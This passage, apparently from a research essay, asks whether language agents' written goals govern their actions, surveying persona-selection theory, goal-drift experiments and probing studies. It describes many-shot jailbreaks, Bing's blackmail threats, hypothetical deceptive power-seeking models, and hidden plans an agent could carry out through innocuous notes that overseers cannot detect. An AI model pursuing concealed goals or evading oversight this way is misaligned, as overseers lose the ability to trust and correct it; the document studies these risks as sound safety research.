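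Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. You ask a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then ask it yes-or-no questions. A person would pick an object at the start, but the model only produces answers that fit its earlier ones, so at any point many objects are still possible. If you give up, the chatbot names an object. If you regenerate that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well, though it can't have picked both at the start. Shanahan and colleagues call the set of remaining possibilities a superposition, meaning a probability distribution over characters that narrows as the text grows. They take no position on whether anything inside the network represents those characters.

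An easy remedy, given in a footnote to the paper, is to have the agent write the object down in a monologue that the user doesn't see. Scaffolded agents do this all the time, and once "teapot" is in the memory file, later calls will probably stick to it. The simulator view can explain this advantage of written goals, since a stored sentence rules out the characters that don't fit it. But the sentence leaves open everything on which the remaining characters differ, just as "teapot" doesn't settle whether the pot is chipped.

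Later text can also displace the original role. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing search engine, running on a version of GPT-4, threatened some users with blackmail and told others that it loved them. Shanahan and colleagues explain this by noting that the designers' short description of a character is only the first part of the context. The ongoing conversation adds to that description or overwrites it, and the model can draw on the many rejected lovers and rogue computers in its training text.

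They deny that such episodes expose the model's true self. In their view the simulator has no agenda, and there is only "role-play all the way down". This offers limited reassurance, because they concede that once a character can send email or use other tools, the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one "starts to look a little moot". A simulated swindler can still cause a company to lose real money. They also limit their account to base models before any reinforcement learning.

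### The simulated human's unstated goals

The commenter who told Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that a simulated human may have unstated goals also argued that those goals would be hard to find. People don't state most of their goals, and others find them hard to observe. A simulated human's goals should be hard to observe for much the same reasons.

The argument has some force because the people who wrote the training text had motives that affected their writing but often went unstated. A purchase order doesn't mention that the clerk wants to impress a new manager or get home by five, but accounting for such motives can help a model predict what the clerk writes. When the same model continues a prompt about a purchasing clerk, it may supply similar motives without being asked.

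Many of these unstated goals are useful. The model in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's Lego example avoids flipping the brick by inferring what a person giving that instruction would want. The purchasing agent depends on the same ability to interpret "adequate". But training a model to predict text doesn't guarantee that it will fill in only the purposes the developer had in mind. The common sense that solves the Lego problem and the unstated motives that worry the commenter both come from modelling people.

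How much trouble those motives cause depends on how stable they are. A clerk who wants to get home by five in one call and wants to work overtime in the next will be erratic, but won't pursue a hidden aim for long. An unstated motive becomes a lasting goal only if many different contexts lead the model to infer it. The commenter thought that models also have goals affecting which kind of human they simulate, and that we would know approximately what these are because we know how developers trained the model. The commenter then asked, "But how do we tell whether approximately is good enough?" Neither side answered in the discussion.

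### What post-training does to the characters

The simulator view also has to explain what post-training changes. In 2021, Askell and colleagues got a base model to act as an assistant by prompting it with fourteen sample conversations in which a character called the Assistant behaves helpfully. These conversations leave much about the Assistant unspecified. In the 2025 essay *the void*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the Assistant started out as an ill-defined character and became more definite as people used it.

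Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, offer the most developed version of the view for trained assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they don't claim that the basic idea is new. In their account, prediction training gives the model a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example then counts as evidence. If the developers reward a reply, the hypotheses on which the Assistant would give that reply become more probable and the others become less so. This narrows the distribution, and the context narrows it further whenever someone uses the model. They advise predicting what an AI assistant will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

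In the equation, post-training changes the probability of each *z* before the agent reads its files. Suppose it has raised the odds on the frugal clerk from 9:1 to 9,999:1. The entry praising the brand still divides those odds by 12, but the probability of picking the cheapest supplier now stays at about 0.98. Successful post-training should therefore make written goals more dependable. But post-training could also make an unwanted character equally hard to dislodge, and no file would show which kind of character it had reinforced.

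Enough text can override even a strongly trained character. *The persona selection model* treats many-shot jailbreaks as an example. In these attacks, a user fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, which together become overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. Models can also drift from their usual character in ordinary use, and *The Assistant Axis* reports an internal measure that predicts this drift.

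### Whether the Assistant is all there is

If the Assistant were the only source of goals in the system, anyone who understood its character would understand the agent. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether it is the only source, and describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop doing so. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no goals of its own.

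They place a router between these. It is a simple mechanism that post-training might create to choose which persona appears. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob sincerely doesn't know, so an overseer looking for a deceptive character would find none, even though the system as a whole is withholding what it knows.

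The story around the Assistant could also matter. Marks and colleagues imagine a model predicting the text of a novel in which a helpful assistant slowly becomes corrupt. The Assistant in the early chapters has no plan to change, so an accurate account of its goals at that stage would not reveal its later corruption.

They give two reasons for thinking that personas account for most of a trained assistant's goal-directed behaviour. Post-training may mainly bring out abilities the model already has, and reusing existing models of people is an easy way for the network to fit the new training data. Evidence for the first is mixed. In 2025, Guo and colleagues found that language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but Donoway and colleagues found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities.

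Even Marks and colleagues doubt the strictest version of the theory, on which post-training only updates the probabilities of sources. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the Assistant would get a pleasant probability problem; if tails, it would have to write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the *user's* words, so a pure predictor should have treated the coin as fair. It continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants, it generally favoured the outcome the Assistant prefers, while the base model usually gave each side a probability of about half.

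So the Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't writing. The model itself may have acquired those preferences. It's also possible that the Assistant's traits have carried over to other characters, or that the model now predicts that stories will turn out as the Assistant would like. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and Marks and colleagues don't claim that it does.

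### Has reward training turned the simulator into an agent?

Janus argued that a predictor has no goals of its own because of how developers train it. During prediction training, the model never acts on its own output. Training scores each guess at the next token and ignores anything the guess might lead to, so it doesn't reward the model for steering events. This argument doesn't hold for reinforcement learning, where the model produces whole attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to reward. This kind of training can also create goal-directed behaviour with no human characters to copy. In 2017, Silver and colleagues used it to train networks from random starting weights to superhuman skill at chess and Go.

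In the discussion of *the persona selection model*, one critic drew on *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, to describe how the change might happen. In this account, early post-training makes the character a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and heavy training on tasks then changes it to fit what earns reward. "Honest" might come to allow convenient half-truths. The model might begin gathering resources to help the user and end up pursuing them whether or not they help. The critic thought the line between the Assistant and the model was "breaking down" at this stage, because the model was no longer close to a text predictor.

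When one of the theory's defenders asked, the critic replied that it would be the same Assistant throughout, not a shoggoth, but changed so much that the word "Assistant" would be misleading. The defender compared this to the forelimbs of mammals, which share an ancestor but can look nothing alike. The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear, and disagree mainly about how long the trained character will keep resembling anyone in the original text.

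Another critic questioned the evidence for personas. The theory's defenders cite a finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it express malicious wishes in unrelated conversations, as if it had inferred a malicious character. The critic argued that most people who write insecure code are merely careless, so the defenders could also have counted it as a success if the model had stayed friendly. A defender replied that the code in question looks deliberately bad, and that the theory predicts only that the model will become more malicious than the original. The defender had a better example in a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as though it were the nineteenth century. The critic admitted that this was harder to explain away, but still wanted the defenders to use the theory to predict surprising results in advance.

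Marks and colleagues accept that much larger amounts of post-training could produce goals that belong to no persona. They add that developers increased post-training substantially during 2025, but their impression is that their theory predicted behaviour no worse as a result.

If the critics are right, the simulator view loses its most useful guidance, that the thing behind the text resembles a kind of person. The equation would still apply, but *z* would include tendencies that no human author ever had. The written goal would still be an incomplete guide to the agent's goals, because a preference the model had learned from reward would be missing from the agent's files. Studying the training tasks would be a better way to guess that preference than imagining a person such as a clerk.

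## What does each view predict about hidden goals?

Everyone in this dispute accepts that a person can read all of an agent's stored text and that nobody can read the network in the same way. They disagree about what happens between the text and the action. Each cycle of a scaffolded agent has two steps:

context = scaffold(files, observations)

action = model(context)

A programmer can work out the first step by reading the code, but the second depends on the weights. The views disagree about whether knowing the files and the code is enough to trace how text leads to action, or whether part of the process is missing because it happens inside the model.

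Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the files and code are enough for practical purposes. On this written-goal view, the scaffold makes a sentence function as a desire, and the model interprets it in the common-sense way any competent English speaker would. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) similarly claims that English is a language agent's "language of thought", the philosopher Jerry Fodor's term for an inner code in which thinking takes place.

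*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) gives a reason to doubt that the sentence settles so much. It compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. You can tell the system what the camera has shown so far, but not what is true outside the camera's view. By the same reasoning, a developer who writes "You want the cheapest supplier" has told the model only that this sentence exists. What the model infers from the sentence depends on what it already knows. Suppose it reads that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might infer that he went home to his family, while one that knows he grew up there might infer an earthquake instead.

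### Four things called a hidden goal

A character motive is an unstated aim of the character that the text depicts, such as the purchasing clerk's wish to impress a new manager.

A model can also have a casting tendency, meaning that it depicts some characters more readily than others. This tendency can lead to an outcome that no character wants. *The persona selection model* gives the example of a model post-trained to keep users engaged. The model might learn a simple routine that in effect searches for a persona each user finds engaging, though none of the personas cares whether the user stays.

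A trained disposition is a tendency that post-training leaves in the model and that shows in every character the model depicts. If the tendency were a preference for one supplier, the frugal clerk, the brand-loyal clerk and a pirate would all favour that supplier. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of models playing characters in stories, describes default dispositions of this kind, mainly caution. Caution alone is hardly a goal, but a disposition that steered every character towards the same outcome would count as one.

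If the predictor itself had a goal, it would choose characters or individual words to serve that goal. Hubinger and colleagues list several possibilities for what a language model might be, including an agent that maximises its long-run predictive accuracy and a deceptive agent trying to gain power. The first kind of agent might write dull text now because the text that follows it is easier to predict.

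A casting tendency and a predictor's goal could both make the model change characters at convenient moments. *The persona selection model* predicts that the mechanism behind a casting tendency would be much simpler than the personas it chooses between, and would work poorly in situations unlike its training. The mechanism's aim should therefore be easy to guess from the training tasks. A predictor with its own goal could plan, and might abandon its characters altogether.

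However, the one behind the mask could be another persona instead of the predictor. *The persona selection model* also describes a human-like persona that plays the Assistant and might distort the part, as an actor playing Hamlet might have him call for higher pay for actors. That persona's aim would be a character motive, even though no text introduces the character.

The written-goal view can admit that all four kinds of hidden goal are possible, as long as character motives stay subordinate to the written goal and the other three are weak or unable to steer the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a GPT-10 that has a predictor's goal, and they argue that it would struggle to act on that goal. The simulator view treats character motives and casting tendencies as normal. It can also accept trained dispositions, if they are traits of the Assistant that have spread to other characters.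 But its supporters doubt or deny that the predictor has a goal.

### Goals that belong to the model

A third view, the trained-goal view, is that post-training gives the model stable goals of its own. On this view, as on the simulator view, an agent's files are an incomplete guide to its goals, but the missing part depends on what training rewarded rather than on what sort of person would have written the files. Some evidence, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's coin-flip predictions, seems to fit the trained-goal view better than either of the other two.

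It is hard to distinguish having a goal from playing a character who has it. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the things we converse with as quasi-agents with quasi-desires. A quasi-desire is a state we can usefully treat as a desire when explaining behaviour, whether or not it is one. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, discuss his suggestion that persistence distinguishes having a goal from role-playing one. If a model always does what a certain character would do, calling it role-play doesn't improve our predictions, so we might as well attribute the character's goals to the model. Berger and Dung add that two systems could behave identically and still work differently inside, and that nobody has settled how much persistence is enough.

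They also take Shanahan's *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) to allow that some dialogue agents may be best understood as having beliefs and desires. The difference between the simulator view and the trained-goal view may therefore shrink as characters become more stable.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that if a post-trained model has a self at all, that self is the Assistant. On this version of the trained-goal view, the model's goals are those of a character it seldom stops playing, and they should fade when something moves the model out of that character. On another version, reward training leaves goals that no recognisable character has, and these should remain when the model leaves the Assistant character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) allows for such goals in principle. It defines a persona as a stable profile that we can interpret as a character with broadly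 coherent beliefs and values, and accepts that a model might have profiles we can't interpret that way.

### Five tests

The three views predict different results for five things an experimenter could do to an agent. The comparison works only if the agent stays competent at the task, since we learn nothing about goals from a new model that cannot add up prices.

| Test | Written-goal view | Simulator view | Trained-goal view |
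|---|---|---|---|
| Change the written goal | The agent pursues the new goal | The old character may persist | The task changes but the model's preference stays |
| Clear the memory and keep the goal | Any hidden plan disappears | Character motives return to their starting odds | The preference returns at once |
| Keep the scaffold and swap the model | Same goal, different skill | A different character may appear | The preference changes with the post-training |
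| Alter cues irrelevant to the goal | No change | Change if the cue is evidence about the character | Little change, unless training linked the cue to reward |
| Read only the text and forecast behaviour | Accurate forecasts | Errors where the text leaves the character open | Errors in a consistent direction |

Suppose the purchasing agent's instruction changes from finding the cheapest supplier to finding the fastest. On the written-goal view, the agent now picks the fastest, because the scaffold includes the new instruction in every planning call. On the simulator view, the new instruction is one piece of evidence among many. If the agent's memory is full of brand-loyal purchases, the model could keep simulating the same clerk, who might find fault with the fastest supplier too. On the trained-goal view, the agent takes on the new task but still leans towards the supplier its training favoured,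 at least when the instruction leaves room for judgement.

Clearing the memory separates the simulator and trained-goal views more sharply. Suppose the experimenter deletes the entry praising a brand in the example of the two clerks. If the entry had made the brand-loyal clerk more likely, the probability of choosing the cheapest supplier should rise from 0.59 back to 0.91. If a trained preference for the brand was keeping that probability low, it should stay near 0.59. On the written-goal view, clearing the memory should remove a secret long-term plan but not the written goal, so the agent should keep pursuing the written goal.

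If an experimenter swaps the model, the written-goal view implies that the agent will pursue the same goal with more or less skill, since both models understand English. On the simulator view, two models could infer different clerks from the same files, just as they could draw different conclusions from Hubinger's move. On the trained-goal view, changes in the goal should follow post-training, so two models built from the same base but post-trained differently should show different preferences, and each should keep its preference in any scaffold. *ANIMASK* describes a similar division, in which the persona fixes who the character is but "the model sets how far the character will go".

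On the written-goal view, irrelevant cues such as the tone of a memo or the name of the clerk should not affect the agent's behaviour, because the goal sentence still means the same thing. On the simulator view, a sloppy memo suggests a careless clerk, so the agent's behaviour should shift in a direction a person could guess. A trained preference should hold steady unless the cue was correlated with reward during training, as signs of being in a test might have been. The experimenter has to decide beforehand which cues are irrelevant, because otherwise any surprising result could be explained by claiming that the cue was relevant after all.

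In the forecasting test, someone reads the files and the scaffold's code, but cannot run the model, and predicts the agent's next actions. The written-goal view implies that these predictions should be accurate even in new situations. On the simulator view, they should be accurate where the text determines what the agent will do and less accurate elsewhere, with errors that vary between runs. Reading the agent's written reasoning as well might not remove these errors. Hubinger and colleagues argue that trusting such reasoning requires knowing what sort of reasoner the model is predicting. On the trained-goal view, the errors should be in the same direction for every agent that uses the model, so a forecaster who had seen enough errors could correct for the bias.

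### Results that would count against each view

The written-goal view would be hard to defend if an irrelevant cue or a switch to a different model changed what a competent agent pursued, or if people with access to all its files predicted its behaviour badly. A few odd cases wouldn't refute it, since Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim only that language agents make goals much easier to read.

A preference that survived changes of goal, memory and character would count against the simulator view, especially if no human author would have had it. Large effects from cues that suggest nothing about an author would also count against it. Strings of apparent nonsense can already make models comply with requests that they normally refuse. *The persona selection model* attributes this to faults in how the model renders the Assistant, and compares it to getting a story's author drunk. This may be right,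 but if every awkward result is explained this way, no result could count against the simulator view.

Berger and Dung complain more broadly that people who offer role-play explanations often don't state what those explanations predict. A model that is good at playing a deceiver will behave like one. Even if researchers found a belief represented inside the network, it might be the character's belief and not the model's. Researchers have explained one case of apparent deception both as the Assistant pretending to be more compliant and as a switch between two characters, neither of whom was pretending. A supporter of the simulator view should therefore name the expected character, and say what would replace it, before seeing the results.

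The trained-goal view would lose support if every departure from the written goal disappeared when the context suggested a different character, or if models with very different post-training departed from their instructions in the same ways.

Berger and Dung suggest a further difference for goals with no natural stopping point, such as making as much money as possible. An agent that really has such a goal has an incentive to use extreme means, including deceiving anyone who might stop it. A model playing a character who wants money should go only as far as that sort of character would. Most people who want money don't pursue it by every available means, though some fictional villains do.

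### How long a hidden goal can last

A hidden goal doesn't need a stored plan if the model works out the same plan again on each call, as one of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's critics pointed out. Suppose a disposition leads an agent to steer a contract towards a favoured firm. The agent gets a quote from the firm, raises doubts about a rival, and then recommends the firm. After the first step, the memory contains an ordinary note that the quote has arrived. On the next call, the model reads this note and still has the same disposition, so raising doubts about the rival is again the natural next step. The notes that record honest work also let the model see how far the hidden plan has got.

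Recalculation works only when the goal and the situation determine the next step. An agent whose scheme depends on an arbitrary password would have to write it down because, as with the object in twenty questions, nothing ensures that the next call will generate the same one. Recalculation therefore works better for a simple preference than for an elaborate scheme.

It also matters how reliably the goal is revived. If each call revives it with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that it guides *n* calls in a row is *r*ⁿ. For a scheme of 20 steps, this is about one in a million when *r* is 0.5, 36 per cent when *r* is 0.95 and 82 per cent when *r* is 0.99. A plain bias doesn't need an unbroken run, since an agent that favours a supplier in half its calls still sends that supplier a good deal of extra business. The calls are not really independent, however, when the agent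 keeps records of its purchases.

A character's motive lasts as long as the context keeps suggesting that character. Chalmers ties his quasi-agents to the memory of a conversation, which for a chatbot might last an afternoon. An agent that maintains its own files could keep the same motive for months.

A model's tendencies to cast certain characters last longer because they are in the weights, but they show only when the text leaves the choice of character open. *Where is the Mind?* proposes that personas occupy stable regions in a model's internal states, which would explain how an unwanted persona can recur without anyone prompting for it.

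A trained disposition or a predictor's goal could last until developers change the weights, and every agent running on the model would share it. Clearing the memory would not remove either one, but replacing the model would, unless similar training had given the new model the same goal. The old files would still be there, though, and if they suggested a brand-loyal clerk, the new model might infer the same character from them.

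## Does the written goal determine what the agent does?

One way to test whether a written goal determines what an agent does is to delete the goal while the agent is working. If the agent depends on the written goal at every step, it should stop and ask what its task is.

### Deleting the goal

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 400 moments from the middle of recorded tasks in three text environments: 150 from ALFWorld (household chores), 150 from ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and 100 from WebShop (online shopping). At each moment, they replaced every copy of the task with "xxxx". They kept the past actions, the current observation and the list of possible actions, but removed the agent's earlier reasoning because it might have revealed the goal. They told each model in the prompt that it could either act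 or ask the user a question, and collected ten responses from each model at each moment.

The models usually acted. The table gives the percentage of responses in which they did so without asking about the task.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
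| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |

Some of these actions, such as looking around, would have been reasonable under almost any goal, but others would not. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted 960 times in WebShop, and in 920 of those responses it acknowledged that the task was missing or unclear. Another model judged that all 920 actions depended on the missing details. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the user's goal had not been stated, reasoned that grey must be the right colour for the curtains because it had just clicked on grey, and bought them.

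The models acted more often when the history suggested a next step. An agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe will probably open the safe, whereas an agent that has only picked up the phone still has to decide where to take it. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7 per cent of its responses when the history suggested a next step and in 28.9 per cent when it did not.

The reasoning about the curtains makes some sense, because the history came from a run in which the task was available. The earlier click on grey is therefore some evidence of what the user wanted. The experiment shows that an agent's past actions can substitute for a written goal, at least for the next step, but not that models ignore the written goal when they have it.

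Liu and colleagues also ran whole tasks from the start with damaged descriptions. In ALFWorld they shortened "put a kettle in the shelf" to "kettle shelf", which keeps most of the useful information, and GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate hardly changed. In ScienceWorld they removed details such as the rule for which result goes with which box. The model's success rate fell from 84 per cent to 35 per cent when it couldn't ask for the missing rule, and to 52 per cent when it could, though it asked in only about a fifth of those runs. So the goal text affects what the agent achieves when the information isn't available elsewhere.

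### Replacing the goal

A stricter test gives the agent a complete new task that makes its next recorded action wrong. If the recorded agent chose a blue product, the task might now ask for red. Liu and colleagues built 458 such cases, checked that the new task was still possible in each, and measured how often a model took the old action anyway:

persistence = responses that repeat the old action / all responses

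Persistence rose during supervised fine-tuning, a kind of post-training in which a model learns to reproduce recorded responses, in 20 of 21 combinations of model and environment. The seven models were small and medium-sized open models. In ALFWorld, persistence rose from 0.6 to 14.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B, from 2.6 to 42.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.0 to 55.0 per cent for Ministral-8B. Part of the rise may come from formatting, because a response in the wrong format counts as not repeating the action, and models probably make more formatting mistakes before training. But persistence also rose in 20 of 21 combinations between the 20th training update and the 800th, and by the 20th the models had had some practice with the format.

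Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model can predict the next action in a recording in two ways. It can base its prediction on what the task requires, or it can continue the familiar sequence of actions. If the recorded agent was competent, both methods give the same answer, so training reinforces either one. Attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, shifted during fine-tuning from the task description to the current observation, as this explanation predicts. This is weak evidence by itself because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, later tokens can carry information about the task.

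Training a model to restate its task before acting did not ensure that it acted on what it wrote. After such training, Qwen3-8B correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

Their remedy changes the training objective. For each recorded response, they compare how badly the model predicts it under a similar but different task with how badly it predicts it under the real one:

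ρ = *L*(different task) / *L*(real task)

Here *L* is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens, so a less likely response has a larger *L*. A high ρ means that changing the task makes the old response much less likely. Training adds a penalty whenever ρ falls below its value at the start of fine-tuning. With this penalty, Qwen3-8B repeated the old action less often, and its average success on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5 to 47.6 per cent. The replacement task had to be similar to the real one; randomly chosen tasks gave little or no improvement. How closely an agent follows its written goal therefore depends partly on training choices that do not appear in any file.

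### Keys that open nothing

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a world with few chests and many keys, it collected keys that it had no use for. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were discussing this experiment when they predicted that a language agent told to open chests won't hoard keys. A reader of their argument tried a version of the task on GPT-4, which described taking only two keys, though describing a sensible plan is easier than carrying it out.

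Arghal and colleagues tested something close to the prediction in their grid worlds. When a locked door blocked the way, GPT-OSS-20B fetched the key and reached the goal square in every run. On the map with a key but no door, it sometimes picked up the key anyway. In a third layout, two equally good paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up this key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent on the same map without a key. With about 100 runs of each, that difference could easily be chance.

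The prediction was mostly right for this agent. It used keys to reach the goal and nearly always got there, but a useless key still influenced its route. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction did not fully suppress this. Replacing the key with an object that games don't normally reward, such as a brick, would test their explanation.

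They also looked for the goal inside GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a probe, a much smaller network, to predict what each square of the map contained from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. On 11-by-11 maps, the probe identified 75.7 per cent of squares correctly. The goal square it predicted was on average less than two steps from the real one, even on larger maps.

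Arghal and colleagues used the probe to distinguish a mistaken agent from one that wasn't trying to reach the goal. They worked out the best moves on the map that the probe had decoded. On average, about 58 per cent of the agent's wrong moves were right on this decoded map, which suggests that the agent was often heading for the goal with a faulty idea of where things were. Some of these matches must be due to chance, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal on an open grid. In the densest mazes, where fewer moves are good, the figure was 37 per cent.

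Another probe, meant to decode the agent's plan, predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned in text and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It predicted the first five moves all correctly in at most 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75 to 60 per cent after reasoning, possibly because the model keeps less information about its surroundings once it has chosen a move.

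A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the agent used the information they had decoded, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with ones from a map where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the agent's choice of move only when they did it in every layer of the network at once. They could therefore decode an approximate goal location, but they didn't find a single part of the network that controls the goal. They also knew which square to look for because the prompt named it, and it would be harder to find a goal that nobody has written down.

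### Goal drift

Most of these tests concern a single decision or a short task. Over a long task, an agent may gradually depart from its assigned goal, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it with agents that managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, told the agent to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Other messages then pushed it towards the opposite goal, such as emails from unhappy investors, but never directly told it to change. The main drift score was

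drift = share of budget spent on the goal without pressure − share spent on it with pressure

An agent that went from 80 to 60 per cent would score 0.2.

All four models drifted when the prompt merely stated the goal. They scored from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt told the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and to ignore the other one.

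Emphatic wording was less effective when the agent had to change course. In another set of runs, the agent had instructions to make money until the fund reached a target, then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 trading quarters of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest runs it failed to sell a few of the old ones.

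The agents may have drifted because the goal had become too distant in the context. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length, and drift was mostly much lower. They then replaced the agents' past replies with nonsense. The more nonsense the context contained, the higher the drift score, apparently because the agents copied the pattern of their earlier replies. An agent that copied nonsense couldn't trade, so a high score here didn't mean that it had a different goal. Most of the correlations behind the pattern-copying explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

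Copying past behaviour fits the purchasing clerk example, in which each recorded purchase from a more expensive supplier made another more likely. It also fits Liu and colleagues' explanation, which requires only a tendency to continue sequences, not a simulated clerk or any other character.

Newer models resist pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the investment test on models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. All the newer models barely drifted over 30 quarters. But when they took over a fund from GPT-4o mini and could see the record of its drift in their context, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

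Menon and colleagues also had an agent pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. The trading history stayed in the context, and the agent kept receiving messages that pushed against whichever goal was current. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched. Someone who read only the system prompt would have been wrong about what Qwen and standard Sonnet were pursuing, and the trading history would have been a better guide.

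Current agents can stay on task for much longer when nothing pushes them away from it. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built browser games over about a thousand model calls, and the scaffold condensed the context several times. Between 96 and 100 per cent of what they did still served the task. For gpt-6.1-sol, the figure stayed at 100 per cent on large games, while its adherence to its original plan fell to 91.4 per cent in the last quarter of a run. Most of the unplanned work came from additions approved after the agent made the plan. The goal was therefore a better guide to late behaviour than the plan, but building a game gives an agent little reason to pursue anything else.

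### Do agents use what they remember?

Agents also store notes about what they have done and learned, but these notes do not always guide their later actions. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) altered this stored experience and measured the effect on behaviour. Agents relied on the raw records of earlier runs but often ignored or misread condensed summaries of them. The paper suggests this happens because summaries lack detail, models have biases in how they process them, and models can do some tasks without memory. This is inconvenient for anyone overseeing an agent, because the summaries are much easier to read than the full records.

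Losing most of the record does affect agents. *T1* (2026) describes a round of training in which 98.3 per cent of attempts to summarise the full history failed, leaving the agents with only a short fragment. They repeated work they had finished, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing each memory before the agent uses it. The method compares the model's behaviour without the memory, with it, and with an altered version, and keeps the memories that improve the response. An overseer could use the same comparison to find out which notes influence an agent, though it would take several extra model calls for each note.

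### Lapses and rival goals

An agent that departs from its written goal may have a different goal, or it may simply have lost track. Losing track accounts for many failures on long tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports that web agents that succeeded on 40 to 50 per cent of short tasks fell below 10 per cent when the same tasks were placed within a long history. They mostly forgot the objective and got stuck in loops, which serves no goal. In *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents*, Wang, Pneg and Wang (2026) organised the evidence around the task's requirements before each decision, and average success for GPT-5.6-luna rose from 44.5 to 50.2 per cent. This improvement suggests that the agent had been losing track, although a reminder could also restrain an agent that leaned towards a different goal.

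An agent can also appear to drift from its goal because its instructions are unclear. In Menon and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5-mini performed imperfectly until the researchers specified that the budget included shares the fund already held.

The direction of an agent's errors is better evidence of their cause than their number. An agent that forgets its written goal should make errors of many kinds, while one with a rival goal should make errors that serve that goal. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports strong evidence that coding agents drift more readily in one direction than the other, and lists the model's values among the likely causes, along with pressure and accumulated context. In Arike and colleagues' experiments, pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to have. Both results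 fit the view that agents are also guided by goals they learned in training.

Menon and colleagues' hospital experiment suggests the opposite. They told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, then pressed them to treat the sickest first. Post-training presumably also favours treating the sickest first, yet most of the newer models kept following the original instruction. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the exceptions.

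Changing the goal partway through a run helps rule out incompetence. Qwen3-235B and standard Sonnet invested successfully for profit after the switch, so they could still trade. Menon and colleagues leave open whether the models missed the new instruction or gave more weight to the history. Giving the same agent the new goal with an empty history would show whether the old goal came from the history or from the model.

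Researchers can also ask the agent what its goal is. Arike and colleagues did this at the end of each run, and the models that drifted most were also the most likely to state a goal that conflicted with the assigned one. In many cases, asking these agents would have revealed that the written goal had come to describe them poorly.

### Would a more explicit goal structure help?

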